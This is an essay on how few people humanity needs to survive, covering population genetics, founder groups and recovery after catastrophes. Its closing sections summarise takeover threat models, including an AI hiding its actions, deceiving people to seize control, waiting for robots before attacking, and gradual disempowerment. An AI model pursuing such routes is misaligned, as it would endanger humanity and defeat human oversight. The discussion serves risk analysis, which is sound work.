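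### Do all species need several thousand?

Estimates that include more dangers are usually higher. In 2003 David Reed and colleagues used simulations to estimate how many adults 102 vertebrate species needed for a 99% chance of lasting 40 generations, which for people would be about 1,000 years. The mean estimate was 7,316 adults and the median was 5,816, according to *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes*. In 2007 Lochran Traill and colleagues collected 287 published estimates for 212 species, adjusted them to the same standard, and found a median of 4,169. Traill and others later concluded that populations need at least 5,000 adults, which a popular summary called a "magic number" for animals and plants.

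Flather and colleagues tested that claim against the data behind it and rejected it. Ecologists had followed half of the populations in the 2003 analysis for less than two generations, and more than a quarter for one generation or less. Longer studies tend to give higher minimums because they include more bad years, so Reed's team had raised each estimate to the level that 40 generations of data would presumably have given. Only two of the studies had lasted more than 15 generations. When Flather and colleagues allowed for the uncertainty in this adjustment, the plausible values ranged from 425 to 54,712, and 5,000 fell outside the plausible range for 61 of the 102 species.

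Estimates for a single species can differ just as widely. Nine estimates for the grizzly bear ranged from 395 to 44,259, and those for the mountain gorilla ranged from 630 to 11,919. Among 52 species with more than one estimate, the highest was typically about 15 times the lowest. Because estimates for the same species vary so much, we can learn little from the similar medians for mammals and birds.

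Some high estimates came from populations that were already declining. A steadily shrinking population has no safe size, so including it can make the estimated minimum almost meaningless. In 2006 Barry Brook and colleagues estimated minimums from counts of 1,198 populations, 561 of which were shrinking, and the median was 1,181. Flather and colleagues found that the median fell to 355 when they kept only roughly stable populations, and to 280 when they also removed extreme results, such as minimums of more than a billion for the rook and some other birds.

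Frankham and colleagues reply that conservation managers often have to act without good data, and that when there is no general rule, politicians or officials usually make the decision unscientifically. This is a fair defence of using 5,000 as a target for protecting wildlife, but it does not show that a human population needs 5,000 people to sustain itself.

Still, an estimate of thousands may be about right. Flather and colleagues suspect that long-term survival usually requires several populations totalling thousands of individuals, though they think the uncertainty around any such figure is about as large as the figure itself.

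Reed's team recommended that a habitat be able to support about 7,000 adult animals. After a catastrophe that left most of the world's land habitable, people would have room for far more than that, so the survivors could start with far fewer people than they would eventually need. The northern elephant seal recovered from perhaps 20 animals because it had room to grow and kept growing.

The number of people needed to sustain a population depends heavily on how far births exceed deaths. In the simplest model, everyone has the same chance of dying or having a child each year, and the probability that bad luck alone wipes out a group of *n* people is (death rate / birth rate)^*n*. If there are four births and three deaths a year for every 100 people, a group of ten has about a 6% chance of dying out, and a group of 50 has less than one chance in a million.

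If deaths rise to 3.9 a year, the risk of extinction is 28% for a group of 50 and 8% for a group of 100. The model ignores age, sex and bad years, and including them would raise the estimated risk for small groups. But it may explain why a few Brazilian societies could recover from fewer than ten people, while a larger group in harsher conditions might disappear.

### Where the figure of 100 people comes from

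Rodriguez uses a minimum of 100 to 1,000 people, which is only about 0.00001% of the present population at the upper end. The lower end goes back to the economist Robin Hanson. In a chapter on social collapse, Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, assumed that humanity would survive if 100 people remained close to one another, and that it would die out within a few generations if fewer did. (The chapter appeared in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008.)

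Hanson offered the figure of 100 people as "a reference point for analysis" and said they would need a healthy environment, close contact and enough resources to get through the change to living as hunter-gatherers. The same chapter mentions that the first human population had perhaps 10,000 members, which some researchers consider the minimum for a sexual species. A reader could therefore cite the chapter for a minimum of either 100 or 10,000.

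Hanson supported the lower number by saying that groups of "about seventy people" had colonised both Polynesia and the Americas. He cited a 1998 genetic study led by Rosalind Murray-McIntosh for Polynesia and a 2005 study by Jody Hey for the Americas, but neither study counted 70 people.

The 1998 study estimated how many women took part in the Polynesian settlement of New Zealand. The researchers examined mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit from their mothers, in 54 Maori volunteers and found only four versions. They then ran more than a million simulations to see how many founding women could have produced so little variety. The Royal Society of New Zealand's *mitochondria & Maori migrations* (2000) gives the result as a minimum of 50 to 100 women. With as many men, there would have been at least 100 to 200 adults, plus any children.

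Later estimates for New Zealand are higher. Whyte, Marshall and Chambers (2005), in *Human Evolution in Polynesia*, used more DNA samples and a more realistic model of population growth, and estimated about 190 founding women, with a range of 170 to 230. *Reconstructing colonization dynamics to establish how human activities transformed island biodiversity* (2024) used a simulation based on archaeological and climate records, and found that a single founding population of about 500 people best explained how settlement spread. The two results agree fairly well, since 190 women and as many men would make 380 adults.

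In *On the Number of New World Founders*, Hey (2005) estimated that the population that founded the Americas had an effective size of about 70. The estimate comes from comparing nine stretches of DNA from Asian and Native American people and modelling an ancestral population that split in two. In the model, the ancestral population had an effective size of about 9,000, and about 0.8% of it founded the American one. Because 70 is an effective size, the number of people who made the journey was probably larger.

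The estimate of 70 is also open to doubt. In the same analysis, the best-supported founding date was about 7,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found American sites about 14,000 years old, a date the analysis did not rule out. The model also assumes that people within each population mated at random, which Hey considers its most problematic assumption. The samples came only from speakers of one proposed family of Native American languages, so the estimate leaves out the ancestors of the Inuit and several other peoples.

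Other geneticists have reached very different numbers. Fagundes, Tagliani-Ribeiro and colleagues (2018), in *How strong was the bottleneck associated to the peopling of the Americas?*, estimated an effective size of about 250 but could not exclude one as large as 4,000. They list earlier estimates ranging from 42 to 5,400. The highest came from a reanalysis of Hey's data that used more mitochondrial DNA and different assumptions about later migration.

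A more basic problem with Hanson's inference is that geneticists can study only the founders who left descendants. Suppose that 20 groups of 70 people set out for new lands and 19 of them died out. Geneticists studying the DNA of people alive today would find evidence of the one successful group of 70 but not of the other 19, so they couldn't tell that a group of that size had only a 5% chance of surviving.

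Some groups of Polynesian settlers probably died out. The Royal Society of New Zealand says that eruptions, war or disease may have wiped out whole groups after they reached New Zealand, leaving no genetic trace. Polynesians also settled Pitcairn and nearby Henderson Island, but had disappeared from both before Europeans arrived.

The founders also differed from the survivors of a catastrophe. They had chosen to travel, and the New Zealand settlers brought crops, tools and a lifetime's practice in using them. Later canoes may have brought more people. But survivors of a modern catastrophe would have metal, books and a better understanding of disease, and might not have to cross an ocean. So a successful founding group shows that a few hundred people can be enough in favourable conditions, but not how likely they are to succeed.

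### Forager bands and crews for the stars

Simulations can include populations that died out, which DNA evidence leaves out. Wobst estimated in 1974, from a model of forager bands, that a population needs 175 to 475 people, or 7 to 19 bands, for its members to find partners reliably. In White's later simulation, about 150 people could usually withstand ordinary chance variation in births, deaths and sex ratio.

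White's figure is lower partly because people in the model could choose partners at any distance. Neither model covers epidemics or famines that strike the whole population. They estimate how many people a population needs to avoid dying out by chance in tolerable conditions, which is a much easier test than Shaffer's.

Researchers have studied a similar question for hypothetical voyages to other stars, because the crew would be completely isolated for centuries. The anthropologist John Moore proposed a crew of about 160 people in 2002. In 2018 Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi calculated that a crew could begin with as few as 98 people and last for 6,300 years. In 2014, however, the anthropologist Cameron Smith recommended 14,000 to 44,000 people for a voyage of only five generations.

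Smith's journey was much shorter but needed at least 140 times as many people as Marin and Beluffi's, mainly because he wanted the travellers to arrive in good genetic health even if a severe catastrophe struck on the way. Marin and Beluffi's crew survived under strict management, with yearly reviews of the ship's population and rules about how many children people could have and with whom. Survivors on Earth would have no such planners, though they could adopt simple rules, such as avoiding marriage between close relatives. They would also have room for their population to grow, whereas a crew's numbers are limited by the size of its ship.

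### Did human ancestors fall to 1,280?

If human ancestors once survived for a long time in very small numbers, that would be some evidence about how small a population can safely be. In 2023, Wangjie Hu and colleagues reported such a case in *Science*. From the genomes of 3,154 living people, they inferred that the ancestral population shrank to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed near that size for about 117,000 years, or well over 4,000 generations.

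Other researchers soon raised doubts. The method detected the crash clearly in African populations but only faintly in others, although all descend from the same ancestors. Hu's team thought a later bottleneck, when people left Africa, had hidden the signal. Nick Ashton and Chris Stringer pointed to archaeological evidence that humans lived in several parts of the world at about that time, which suggests that any crash was not worldwide.

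Two reanalyses have since further weakened the case for a severe bottleneck. Trevor Cousins and Arun Durvasula concluded in 2025 that there was insufficient evidence for one, and Yun Deng, Rasmus Nielsen and Yun Song concluded that it was probably a statistical artefact. The figure of 1,280 is therefore a poor basis for estimating how few people humanity needs.

Even if the bottleneck was real, the head count would have been higher than 1,280, which is an effective population size. As with the founding groups, any other early humans who fell to the same number and died out would have left no trace in the DNA of people alive today.

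### What a sudden crash does to genetic variation

The genetic minimums apply to populations that stay small for many generations, because only then is the loss of genetic variation serious. A sudden crash does less damage. If 50 people from a population of billions survived a catastrophe, and they were a random sample and had children about equally, the next generation would keep about 99% of the survivors' genetic variation.

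Population growth can prevent most of the loss of genetic diversity. If an effective population of 50 grows by 2% a year, each generation is about 1.6 times as large as the one before and loses correspondingly less. The losses over all future generations add up to about 2.5%, compared with 10% after ten generations at a constant 50. With growth of 1% a year, the total is about 4.5%.

Rare versions of genes are more easily lost. If a version makes up one in every 1,000 copies of a gene, a random group of 50 people has about a 90% chance of lacking it. Losing it hardly affects average inbreeding, but it could matter if that version gave resistance to a disease. Survivors in separate places would tend to keep different rare versions, so a few marriages between groups could restore much of the variety each had lost.

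The northern elephant seal probably lost so much of its genetic variation partly because a few males fathered most of the pups. The formula that adjusts for unequal numbers of breeding males and females gives a group of one male and 19 females an effective population size of less than four. Such a group would lose about 13% of its variation in one generation. Most human societies distribute parenthood much more evenly.

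The crested ibis, a wading bird that once ranged across north-east Asia, recovered from even fewer. In 1981 the only known wild birds were two breeding pairs in China and their three chicks. Li, Li and colleagues (2014) report in *Genomic signatures of near-extinction and rebirth of the crested ibis* that there were more than 2,000 by 2014. The birds were badly inbred, and the genome of one had about a sixth as much variation as that of a little egret, a related species that is not endangered. The ibis population was still losing variation as it grew.

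Recovery is possible despite inbreeding on this scale, but the ibis had help that human survivors would lack. Chinese conservationists created a reserve, set up a monitoring station at every nest, and restricted pesticides and habitat destruction. Even so, the population stayed below 100 for much of the next two decades.

A human population has also grown from a tiny founding group. In 1790 fewer than 30 people settled on Pitcairn, which was by then uninhabited. They were mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* and Polynesian men and women. By 1800 only one of the men was still alive, yet the island had nearly 200 inhabitants in 1856. The founders were mostly young, the women had many children, and passing ships later brought supplies and a few newcomers.

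The ibis could easily have died out. The same year observers found the seven birds in China, conservationists caught Japan's last five wild ibises to breed them in captivity, but all five died without offspring.

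## Recovery after a single catastrophe

Suppose Premise 4 holds, so whatever is killing people stops while some are still alive. The survivors still have to feed themselves and raise enough children to replace those who die. Rodriguez considered whether humanity would die out within about a generation after each of three imaginary catastrophes.

| | Half die | 90% die | 99.99% die |
|---|---|---|---|
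| Example | A pandemic | A nuclear war | A war with nuclear and biological weapons |
| Survivors at first | 4 billion | 800 million | 800,000 |
| Other damage | None | Ruined infrastructure, severe cooling | Ruined infrastructure, severe cooling |
| How long leftover supplies last | Up to a year for billions of people, or a decade or more for far fewer | One year to a decade or more | Probably over a decade, until they spoil |
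| Survivors later | 10 to 100 million, if civilisation collapses at all | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Tens of thousands |
| Her verdict on extinction | Exceedingly unlikely | Very unlikely | Fairly unlikely |

At first the survivors would live on what remained in shops, warehouses and grain stores. Rodriguez calls this the grace period, a term from *The Knowledge*, Lewis Dartnell's book about rebuilding civilisation. In that time people would have to learn to farm, fish or hunt, though the between one and two billion who live by subsistence farming already know how to farm. She also checked a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that Henrich's stranded explorers had lacked, and found nearly all of it.

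Radiation would add to the deaths in the second and third cases, but Rodriguez doubts that it could reach everyone. Researchers in the 1980s estimated that a 10,000-megaton nuclear war would leave lethal fallout on about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere. The United States and Russia now have about 2,500 megatons, so she scales the estimate down to 7.5%. Untended reactors might also melt down, but Australia has only one. The Chernobyl accident contaminated an area equal to about 2% of Australia, and most of that area did not receive lethal contamination.

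Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. The third case, in which 99.99% of people die and 800,000 survive, is closer to that range than one would think from her verdict. A death rate of 99.999% would leave 80,000, the upper end of the range. Even with 800,000 survivors, she expects droughts, epidemics and other disasters to reduce them to tens of thousands within decades.

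Rodriguez acknowledges that these estimates rest on very little research and describes the work as a first step. She spent five to ten hours on whether people could live without modern food, water and power systems, and two or three on farming after a nuclear war. The third case, which matters most for extinction, took only about three hours beyond her work on the other two. One sentence in that part calls extinction "fairly likely", which a commenter on her post took to be a slip, since it contradicts the rest.

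### Food in the first years

The length of the grace period is especially uncertain. In her essay, Rodriguez estimated that leftover supplies could feed billions of people for several months to a year. A year later, in the podcast interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she said the food would last only days, or perhaps a couple of weeks, if half the population died and the rest shared everything equally.

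The difference matters most in the second case. With 800 million survivors instead of four billion, each would have five times as much food, but Rodriguez assumes the war would destroy 55% of it. Two weeks' supply would then last about a month, and six months' supply a little over a year. Neither would outlast a nuclear winter, which she thinks could last up to ten years, but a year's food would give people much more time than a month's to move, plant hardier crops or learn to fish.

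Commenters on her post disagree about whether she is too pessimistic or too optimistic. One points out that she left out livestock, including about a billion cattle, and estimates that these animals could provide hundreds of billions of daily rations. Two hundred billion rations would feed 800 million people for about eight months. Another notes that food stocks are about half as large just before the Northern Hemisphere harvest as at the end of the year.

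The first of these commenters also thinks that losing half the population would not make industrial food, water and power systems fail, because half as many people would need half as much food and could farm the better half of the land. The Black Death did not reduce food production per survivor. Another commenter replies that workers would stay at home during such a deadly pandemic and industry would fail for lack of staff. This risk seems serious, because modern cities depend on fuel and transport, whereas medieval peasants grew their food nearby. But the two commenters disagree mainly about how many billions would die, and neither expects extinction.

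Hunger could still do lasting harm. Desperate people might eat the most useful wild plants and animals until none were left, leaving the land able to support fewer foragers than it did before farming. And if too many people shared too little food equally, they might all starve. Rodriguez expects armed groups to seize food instead, and the fighting to die down once there is enough for those who remain. Her critics think it could last longer if groups sought revenge, or if each armed itself because it expected the other to attack. Even so, it is hard to see how survivors with ordinary weapons could kill everyone on several continents.

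There is also disagreement about how cold a nuclear winter would be. A commenter cites a 2022 projection in *Nature Food* that a war could starve about five billion people out of 6.7 billion. Even that would leave well over a billion people alive. Researchers at Los Alamos predicted much less cooling from a war between India and Pakistan, but critics objected that they simulated 40 minutes of fire in a suburb of Atlanta rather than a firestorm in a dense city.

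*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines whether the United States, without foreign trade, could start producing food without outdoor crops before its food stores ran out. It assumes that the disaster harms only farming and leaves people, power stations and factories intact. *No Place to Hide?* suggests why this assumption matters: paper mills and breweries could switch to making food, but a long power failure would disrupt fertiliser supplies and the storage and transport of food. A country that kept its industry might therefore get through a failure of its farms, while survivors in Rodriguez's second and third cases would have to rely mostly on simpler methods.

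Wild foods are a poor substitute for farming. A 2026 review, *Famine Foods*, describes them as emergency stopgaps that are often hazardous to eat. In the famines it examines, death rates depended less on how scarce food was than on whether people had lost their autonomy, their access to the land and their traditional knowledge of it. This suggests that a few thousand experienced farmers and foragers might have better prospects than a much larger group of city dwellers.

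### How long regrowth would take

If *N* people survive and their number grows by a share *g* each year, the time they need to reach eight billion is:

ln(8,000,000,000/*N*) / ln(1 + *g*)

If 1,000 survivors grew in number by 1% a year, they would take about 1,600 years to reach 8 billion (ln 8,000,000 / ln 1.01 = 15.9 / 0.00995). At 0.1% a year, they would take about 16,000 years.

| Survivors | Years at 0.1% growth | Years at 1% | Years at 2% |
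|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15,900 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 8,000 | 13,800 | 1,390 | 700 |
| 800,000 | 9,200 | 930 | 465 |
| 800 million | 2,300 | 230 | 116 |

The time a population takes to recover depends much more on its growth rate than on the number of survivors. A group of 1,000 growing at 1% a year would reach eight billion sooner than a group of 800 million growing at 0.1%.

Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris that population growth of 1% a year was typical of early farming societies. Hanson gives a far lower figure of about 0.07% a year, which doubles the population every thousand years. He estimates that a group of about 100 could return to today's population and productivity within 20,000 years once they could share innovations and grow as early farmers did. At the early farming rate he gives, 100 people would become about 100 million in that time, so reaching today's population would require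 faster growth. Any earlier period of hunting and gathering would add to the 20,000 years.

Survivors of a modern catastrophe could probably beat Hanson's rate, at least at first. He attributes the farmers' slow growth largely to the time it took to domesticate new plants and animals, and survivors would already have domesticated ones. They would also have plenty of empty farmland, and the Brazilian societies' recoveries suggest that people can multiply quickly after a disaster.

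Slow growth is dangerous because the population stays small, and therefore easier to destroy, for longer. Suppose a disaster capable of wiping out any population below a million happens once every 10,000 years on average. If 1,000 survivors grow by 1% a year, they reach a million in about 690 years, and the chance of such a disaster in that time is about 7%. At 0.1%, they need 6,900 years and the chance is 50%.

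Natural disasters are probably much less dangerous than this to a widespread species. Rodriguez cites a 2019 analysis by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who inferred from the long history of the genus *Homo* that the natural risk of extinction is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year. At that rate, the risk over 16,000 years would be less than 2%. But a thousand people in one valley would be far more exposed to natural disasters than the scattered populations on which that estimate is based.

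The estimate also leaves out human-made dangers. A commenter on Rodriguez's post suggests that some groups might regain the ability to use nuclear or biological weapons before anyone restored the laws and treaties that restrain their use. A fast recovery would shorten the time the population stayed small, but it might also bring this danger sooner.

### Would survivors have enough children?

Growth at any of these rates requires births to exceed deaths, which is no longer guaranteed. In almost every rich country, women average fewer than the roughly 2.1 children needed to keep the population steady. If hundreds of millions of people survived and soon rebuilt their economies, low birth rates might persist.

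The argument against a full recovery is that people's ideas about family size change slowly. A woman who had planned to have one or two children might still want only one or two after the power grid failed. Populations boomed during industrialisation because deaths fell well before births did. The boom might be much weaker among survivors who remembered how to prevent disease and still wanted small families. A population of one billion could then peak well below eight billion and start to shrink.

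The usual reply is that groups with large families would eventually dominate. Suppose a population of one billion shrinks by 1% a year while a religious community of 400,000, about the size of today's Amish population, grows by 3% a year. After about 200 years, both groups would have around 140 million people, and the religious community would then outnumber everyone else.

A high-fertility community can keep growing only if enough of its children stay and have large families themselves. If women in the community average six children but two-thirds of the children leave or choose small families, the community barely replaces itself. High fertility can also fade as a group mixes with its neighbours. Early Mormon leaders encouraged very large families, but in a 2011 survey American Mormons reported an average of 2.6 children, compared with 1.8 in the general population.

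The reply still gives good reason to doubt that low birth rates would cause extinction. A population of a billion shrinking by 1% a year would take about 2,000 years to die out, leaving dozens of generations in which at least one group could keep its birth rate high. A population too small to run a modern economy would also lose reliable contraceptives, pensions and long schooling, which are probably among the reasons people have small families. Low birth rates are more likely to keep the population small for centuries than to cause extinction, though a small population would be more vulnerable to a second disaster.

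### The return of industry

People lived without industry for nearly all of their history, so failing to rebuild it would not in itself cause extinction. Hanson argues that whether recovery takes 1,000 years or 100,000 matters little compared with extinction.

Industry needs many more people than survival does, because it depends on specialists who rely on one another's work. A nuclear engineer's skills may be worth millions in a rich country but are useless in a village of 100. Hanson thinks a group of this size could not support industry, and perhaps not even farming. Its members might have to live as hunter-gatherers until there were enough of them to farm, and the population would have to grow further before their descendants could industrialise.

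In a rough draft written in 2019 and 2020 and posted in 2022, Rodriguez estimated how long reindustrialisation might take. She expects farming to return quickly if the climate is suitable, since people in several parts of the world invented it independently after the last ice age. Industrialisation happened only once, in Britain, although some historians think ancient Rome and Song-dynasty China came close. Her best guess is that farming societies would take about 10,000 years to industrialise if history ran again, and her pessimistic guess is 90,000.

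Rodriguez then estimates that what survivors inherited would make recovery 3 to 90 times as fast, which lowers her best guess to between 100 and 3,700 years. She gets this range by multiplying several factors. The largest is a five- to tenfold gain from lasting institutions and values, such as property rights and the scientific method, and she calls this factor very speculative. Without it, recovery would go at between about half and nine times the original speed, and her best guess would become roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years.

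Miners have already taken much of the most accessible fuel and ore, so survivors would have less of both than their ancestors did. Rodriguez doubts that this would prevent recovery. A single surface mine in Wyoming produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850, and charcoal can replace coal for many purposes. However, a mine in Wyoming would not help survivors in New Zealand. Rodriguez is also much less confident that enough resources would remain after several collapses.

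Ruins might be a better source of metal than mines. Survivors could melt down scrap from abandoned cities long before they could run a blast furnace. They could also salvage tools that are very hard to make from scratch. Inventors took 200 to 300 years to produce the first precise metal screws, but someone who found one could use it to make more.

Survivors would not necessarily learn how to rebuild from the ruins around them. Builders in Europe mostly lost the ability to make concrete for centuries and recovered it only in 1824, even though the Pantheon was still standing in Rome. Books would help, though they cannot replace practice, and some would almost certainly survive. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 80,000 of them in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war.

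Rodriguez put the chance of regaining industry before a natural extinction at 97% to 99.99%. This estimate assumes a natural extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, a figure from a 2019 analysis that established with near certainty only that the risk was below 1 in 14,000. At a risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of recovery could be as low as 32% on her pessimistic timetable. By 2022 she had become somewhat more worried that industry would never return, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming harder for hundreds of thousands of years. A war might make such warming more likely if it drove up emissions and then destroyed the technology for removing carbon from the air.

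### Preparing for recovery

Storing food for a small population would be cheap compared with feeding the world. At 2,100 calories a day, one person needs about 220 kilograms of grain a year. Feeding 10,000 people through a ten-year nuclear winter would take about 22,000 tonnes, which would fit in one medium-sized cargo ship. The grain would have to stay dry and be within reach of the survivors, so several stores in places unlikely to be attacked would be safer than one.

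Governments could also prepare to grow food without imports. Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, address the risk that a collapse of trade would cut off the liquid fuel that industrial farming depends on. They used satellite images to measure the gardens and open spaces of a medium-sized city, identified the crops that would yield the most calories and protein per hectare, and considered how much nearby farmland would be needed to supply the rest of the city's food. A city with such a plan, and the seed to carry it out, would need less food from far away.

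Seed banks already hold varieties whose seeds farmers could save from each harvest and replant. The best-known seed bank is in Svalbard, in the Arctic, and survivors in the Southern Hemisphere might be unable to reach it. Rodriguez suggested to Wiblin and Harris spreading similar stores around the world and adding useful machines, each with a book explaining how it works. Governments could publish the locations in their disaster plans.

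Hanson is sceptical about storing modern equipment and books, because machines would soon break and a very small society would have little use for most of the knowledge. This is a good objection to storing a library of advanced engineering for 100 people, but it applies much less to instructions for rotating crops or for treating diarrhoea with sugar, salt and clean water, which would help a group of any size.

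People could also prepare in advance to help survivors find one another. Prisoners in the Second World War built radio receivers from razor blades, pencils and safety pins. Many groups of survivors could probably do the same and pick up broadcasts, provided someone still had a transmitter. Publishing a frequency and a few meeting places beforehand would cost almost nothing.

Hanson proposes a refuge, perhaps deep in a mine, that could shelter a small group through both the disaster and the social collapse. He would fill it with experienced hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, and rotate them with others living that way outside to keep their skills fresh. Refuges make sense only against disasters that some people can withstand better than others. The occupants would also need a way to monitor the surface, because they could lose their advantage by coming out too soon.

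## Catastrophes that continue, including attack by AI

Premise 4 is in doubt when a catastrophe is a continuing pressure, meaning that it keeps killing survivors. It could be an infection that persists in animals, a climate that stays hostile for centuries, or an attacker that keeps looking for people. Hunters were a continuing pressure on the passenger pigeon because they followed its colonies year after year.

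Much of what helps people after a single catastrophe becomes risky if the danger continues. Clearing land, lighting signal fires or gathering in a town could expose survivors to whatever killed everyone else. They might also not have decades of safety in which to learn to farm or find other groups.

### How scattered groups disappear one at a time

Suppose 800 groups of survivors live so far apart that their fates are independent, and each has a 5% chance of being wiped out in a given year. If the danger lasts only one year, about 760 groups survive, and there is practically no chance of losing them all. If the danger continues, about five groups remain after a century, and the chance that any remain after two centuries is about 3%. Starting with ten times as many groups would delay extinction by only about 45 years.

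Because the groups are independent, they don't all fail at once, but they can still fail one by one. They could survive by founding new groups faster than they lose old ones, as in the metapopulation model. The number of groups tends to grow if each founds another every 15 years on average, but if it takes 25 years, the number falls by about 1% a year and eventually reaches zero.

In practice, some groups would be more exposed than others, and losses would slow as the easiest to reach disappeared. Suppose ten of the 800 live in places where the danger is only 0.1% a year. Even if they started no new groups, about eight of the ten would probably still exist after two centuries, when almost all the others had gone. After 5,000 years, the chance that any of them remained would be about 1 in 15. Whether humanity survives a continuing catastrophe therefore depends on how low the danger is in the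 safest places and how long it lasts.

### What RAND found

Vermeer's team at RAND worked out what an AI would have to do to kill everyone with nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate-altering gases, and published the results in May 2025 as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that the team asked what was possible because it doubted that forecasts of the probability of extinction were useful for policy.

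A large, dispersed population protects humanity best against nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, Vermeer thinks some people would most likely survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. There are too few warheads to target everyone or to irradiate all usable farmland.

Vermeer adds that attacks on the most fuel-dense places on Earth would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. This is weaker support than the evidence that farming could continue in parts of the Southern Hemisphere, because a winter milder than the one the asteroid caused might still be too severe for people to survive.

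A large population gave little protection against pathogens. The team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably be close to 100% lethal and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to reach them another way. In the passages that The Sociable quotes, the team could not determine whether an AI using pathogens was likely to cause extinction, but could not rule it out.

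A large, dispersed population would do little to protect humanity from some climate-altering gases. Vermeer does not think an AI could cause extinction by speeding up ordinary global warming, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and remain in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A quantity of these gases weighing less than the plastic people produce each year could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat, though it was unclear what part an AI would play in causing it.

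| Route | Do numbers protect people? | Does dispersal protect people? | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, because the warheads run out | Yes, because they cannot cover all the farmland | No plausible way for an AI to cause extinction |
| Pathogens | Very little | Only if some groups stay isolated | Likelihood unknown, but extinction is possible |
| Climate-altering gases | No | No, if every region becomes too hot | A true extinction threat, but AI's role is unclear |

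Vermeer concludes that an AI would find it very hard, though not quite impossible, to kill everyone. This fairly describes the findings, but only the nuclear case fully supports the argument that a large, dispersed population protects humanity. The gas scenario is hard because someone would have to manufacture a huge quantity of gas without being stopped, which would be no easier if everyone lived in one country.

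The gases would also keep acting without further effort by the attacker. People in a well-stocked refuge could wait out a ten-year nuclear winter, but a refuge that had to last for centuries would need to produce its own food and replace its equipment.

The team studied the three routes separately but noted that a capable attacker might combine them. For example, a pathogen would not have to be as deadly if the attacker could also strike the places where survivors gathered. The team still concluded that extinction by any of these routes was not plausible unless someone or something deliberately tried to cause it.

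### Why an AI would have to manage without people

RAND identified four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- It would need extinction as an objective.
- It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
- It would need to persuade people to help it, and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
- It would need to keep operating without people to maintain it.

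Vermeer's team concluded that an AI lacking any one of the four would fail. But Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

The need to operate without people is most directly relevant to Premise 4. AI systems run on electricity and computers that people maintain. The team expects that if a pandemic killed enough people, this infrastructure would almost certainly shut down and the attack would stop. An AI that still depended on people would be like a pathogen that runs out of hosts, and some isolated groups would probably outlast it.

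An AI that depends on people has a reason to keep some of them alive, but only while it still needs them. An AI that could plan ahead might wait to attack until robots could run the power stations, mines and factories it needed. It might also spare a small number of technicians and kill everyone else.

Current AI systems appear well short of this. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that they could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight and resisting attempts to shut them down. Axios also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

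### An attacker with unlimited time

Critics of RAND's study argue that it addresses the wrong question, because an AI would not have to kill everyone to take power. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI might gain control by a similar show of force, or by deceiving and paying people. If it kept control permanently, it would have unlimited time to kill everyone by any method.

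The possibility of a continuing attack is a serious objection to relying on numbers and dispersal. A well-hidden group that faces a 0.1% chance of destruction each year has about a 90% chance of lasting a century, but it would be unlikely to outlast a search that continued for thousands of years. The attacker's infrastructure would also be unlikely to fail, since an AI in lasting control would presumably have secured its own supply of power and spare parts.

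An AI with unlimited time to kill people might still have no motive to hunt down the last survivors once they posed no threat. But it might cause extinction while pursuing another goal, as the great auk's hunters did.

RAND's team acknowledges that pockets of people could survive a near-extinction, adapt to harsh conditions and start again. But they would have trouble hiding from an attacker with good technology. Satellite images reveal even the gardens of the small Amazonian groups that avoid outsiders. Survivors who avoided clearing land would have to live by foraging, which feeds far fewer people, and their groups might become too small to last.

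Slow threats leave time to respond. An AI that planned to overheat the planet would have to evade international monitoring while it produced the necessary gases. Vermeer recommends restricting such chemicals, reducing the number of nuclear weapons and improving pandemic surveillance, which would all help against human attackers too. However, if an AI already controlled the factories and the police, people might be unable to stop the danger even if they saw it growing for decades.

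### Losing land and influence without an attack

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) challenges RAND's conclusion that extinction would have to be deliberate. The paper uses "omnicide" to mean the killing of all or almost all people, and it includes a scenario in which nobody intends this.

In this scenario, companies first use AI for their correspondence and then replace most of their workers with robots. Some countries give robots legal rights, and AI systems advise politicians and eventually hold office. By the early 2030s, robots make and buy most of the world's goods, while people have little money or political power. Landowners earn more from solar panels and other infrastructure for machines than from crops, so farmland disappears from one region after another. Machines kill the people who revolt, and most of the rest starve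 or die from other side effects of the machine economy.

The more general idea is gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025 and in which people slowly lose control of the large systems they depend on, such as the economy, politics and culture. One of these researchers writes in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that human extinction, whether quick or gradual in this way, could be more likely than not.

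These scenarios reduce the carrying capacity, *K*, the number of people the land can support. A large population gives little protection against that, and dispersal helps only while some inhabited places can still feed people.

The threat could look small for most of the time available to stop it. Suppose machines occupied 1% of the world's farmland and their share doubled every three years. They would occupy about 10% after ten years and all of it after 20. People who waited until machines occupied a third of the farmland would have less than five years left.

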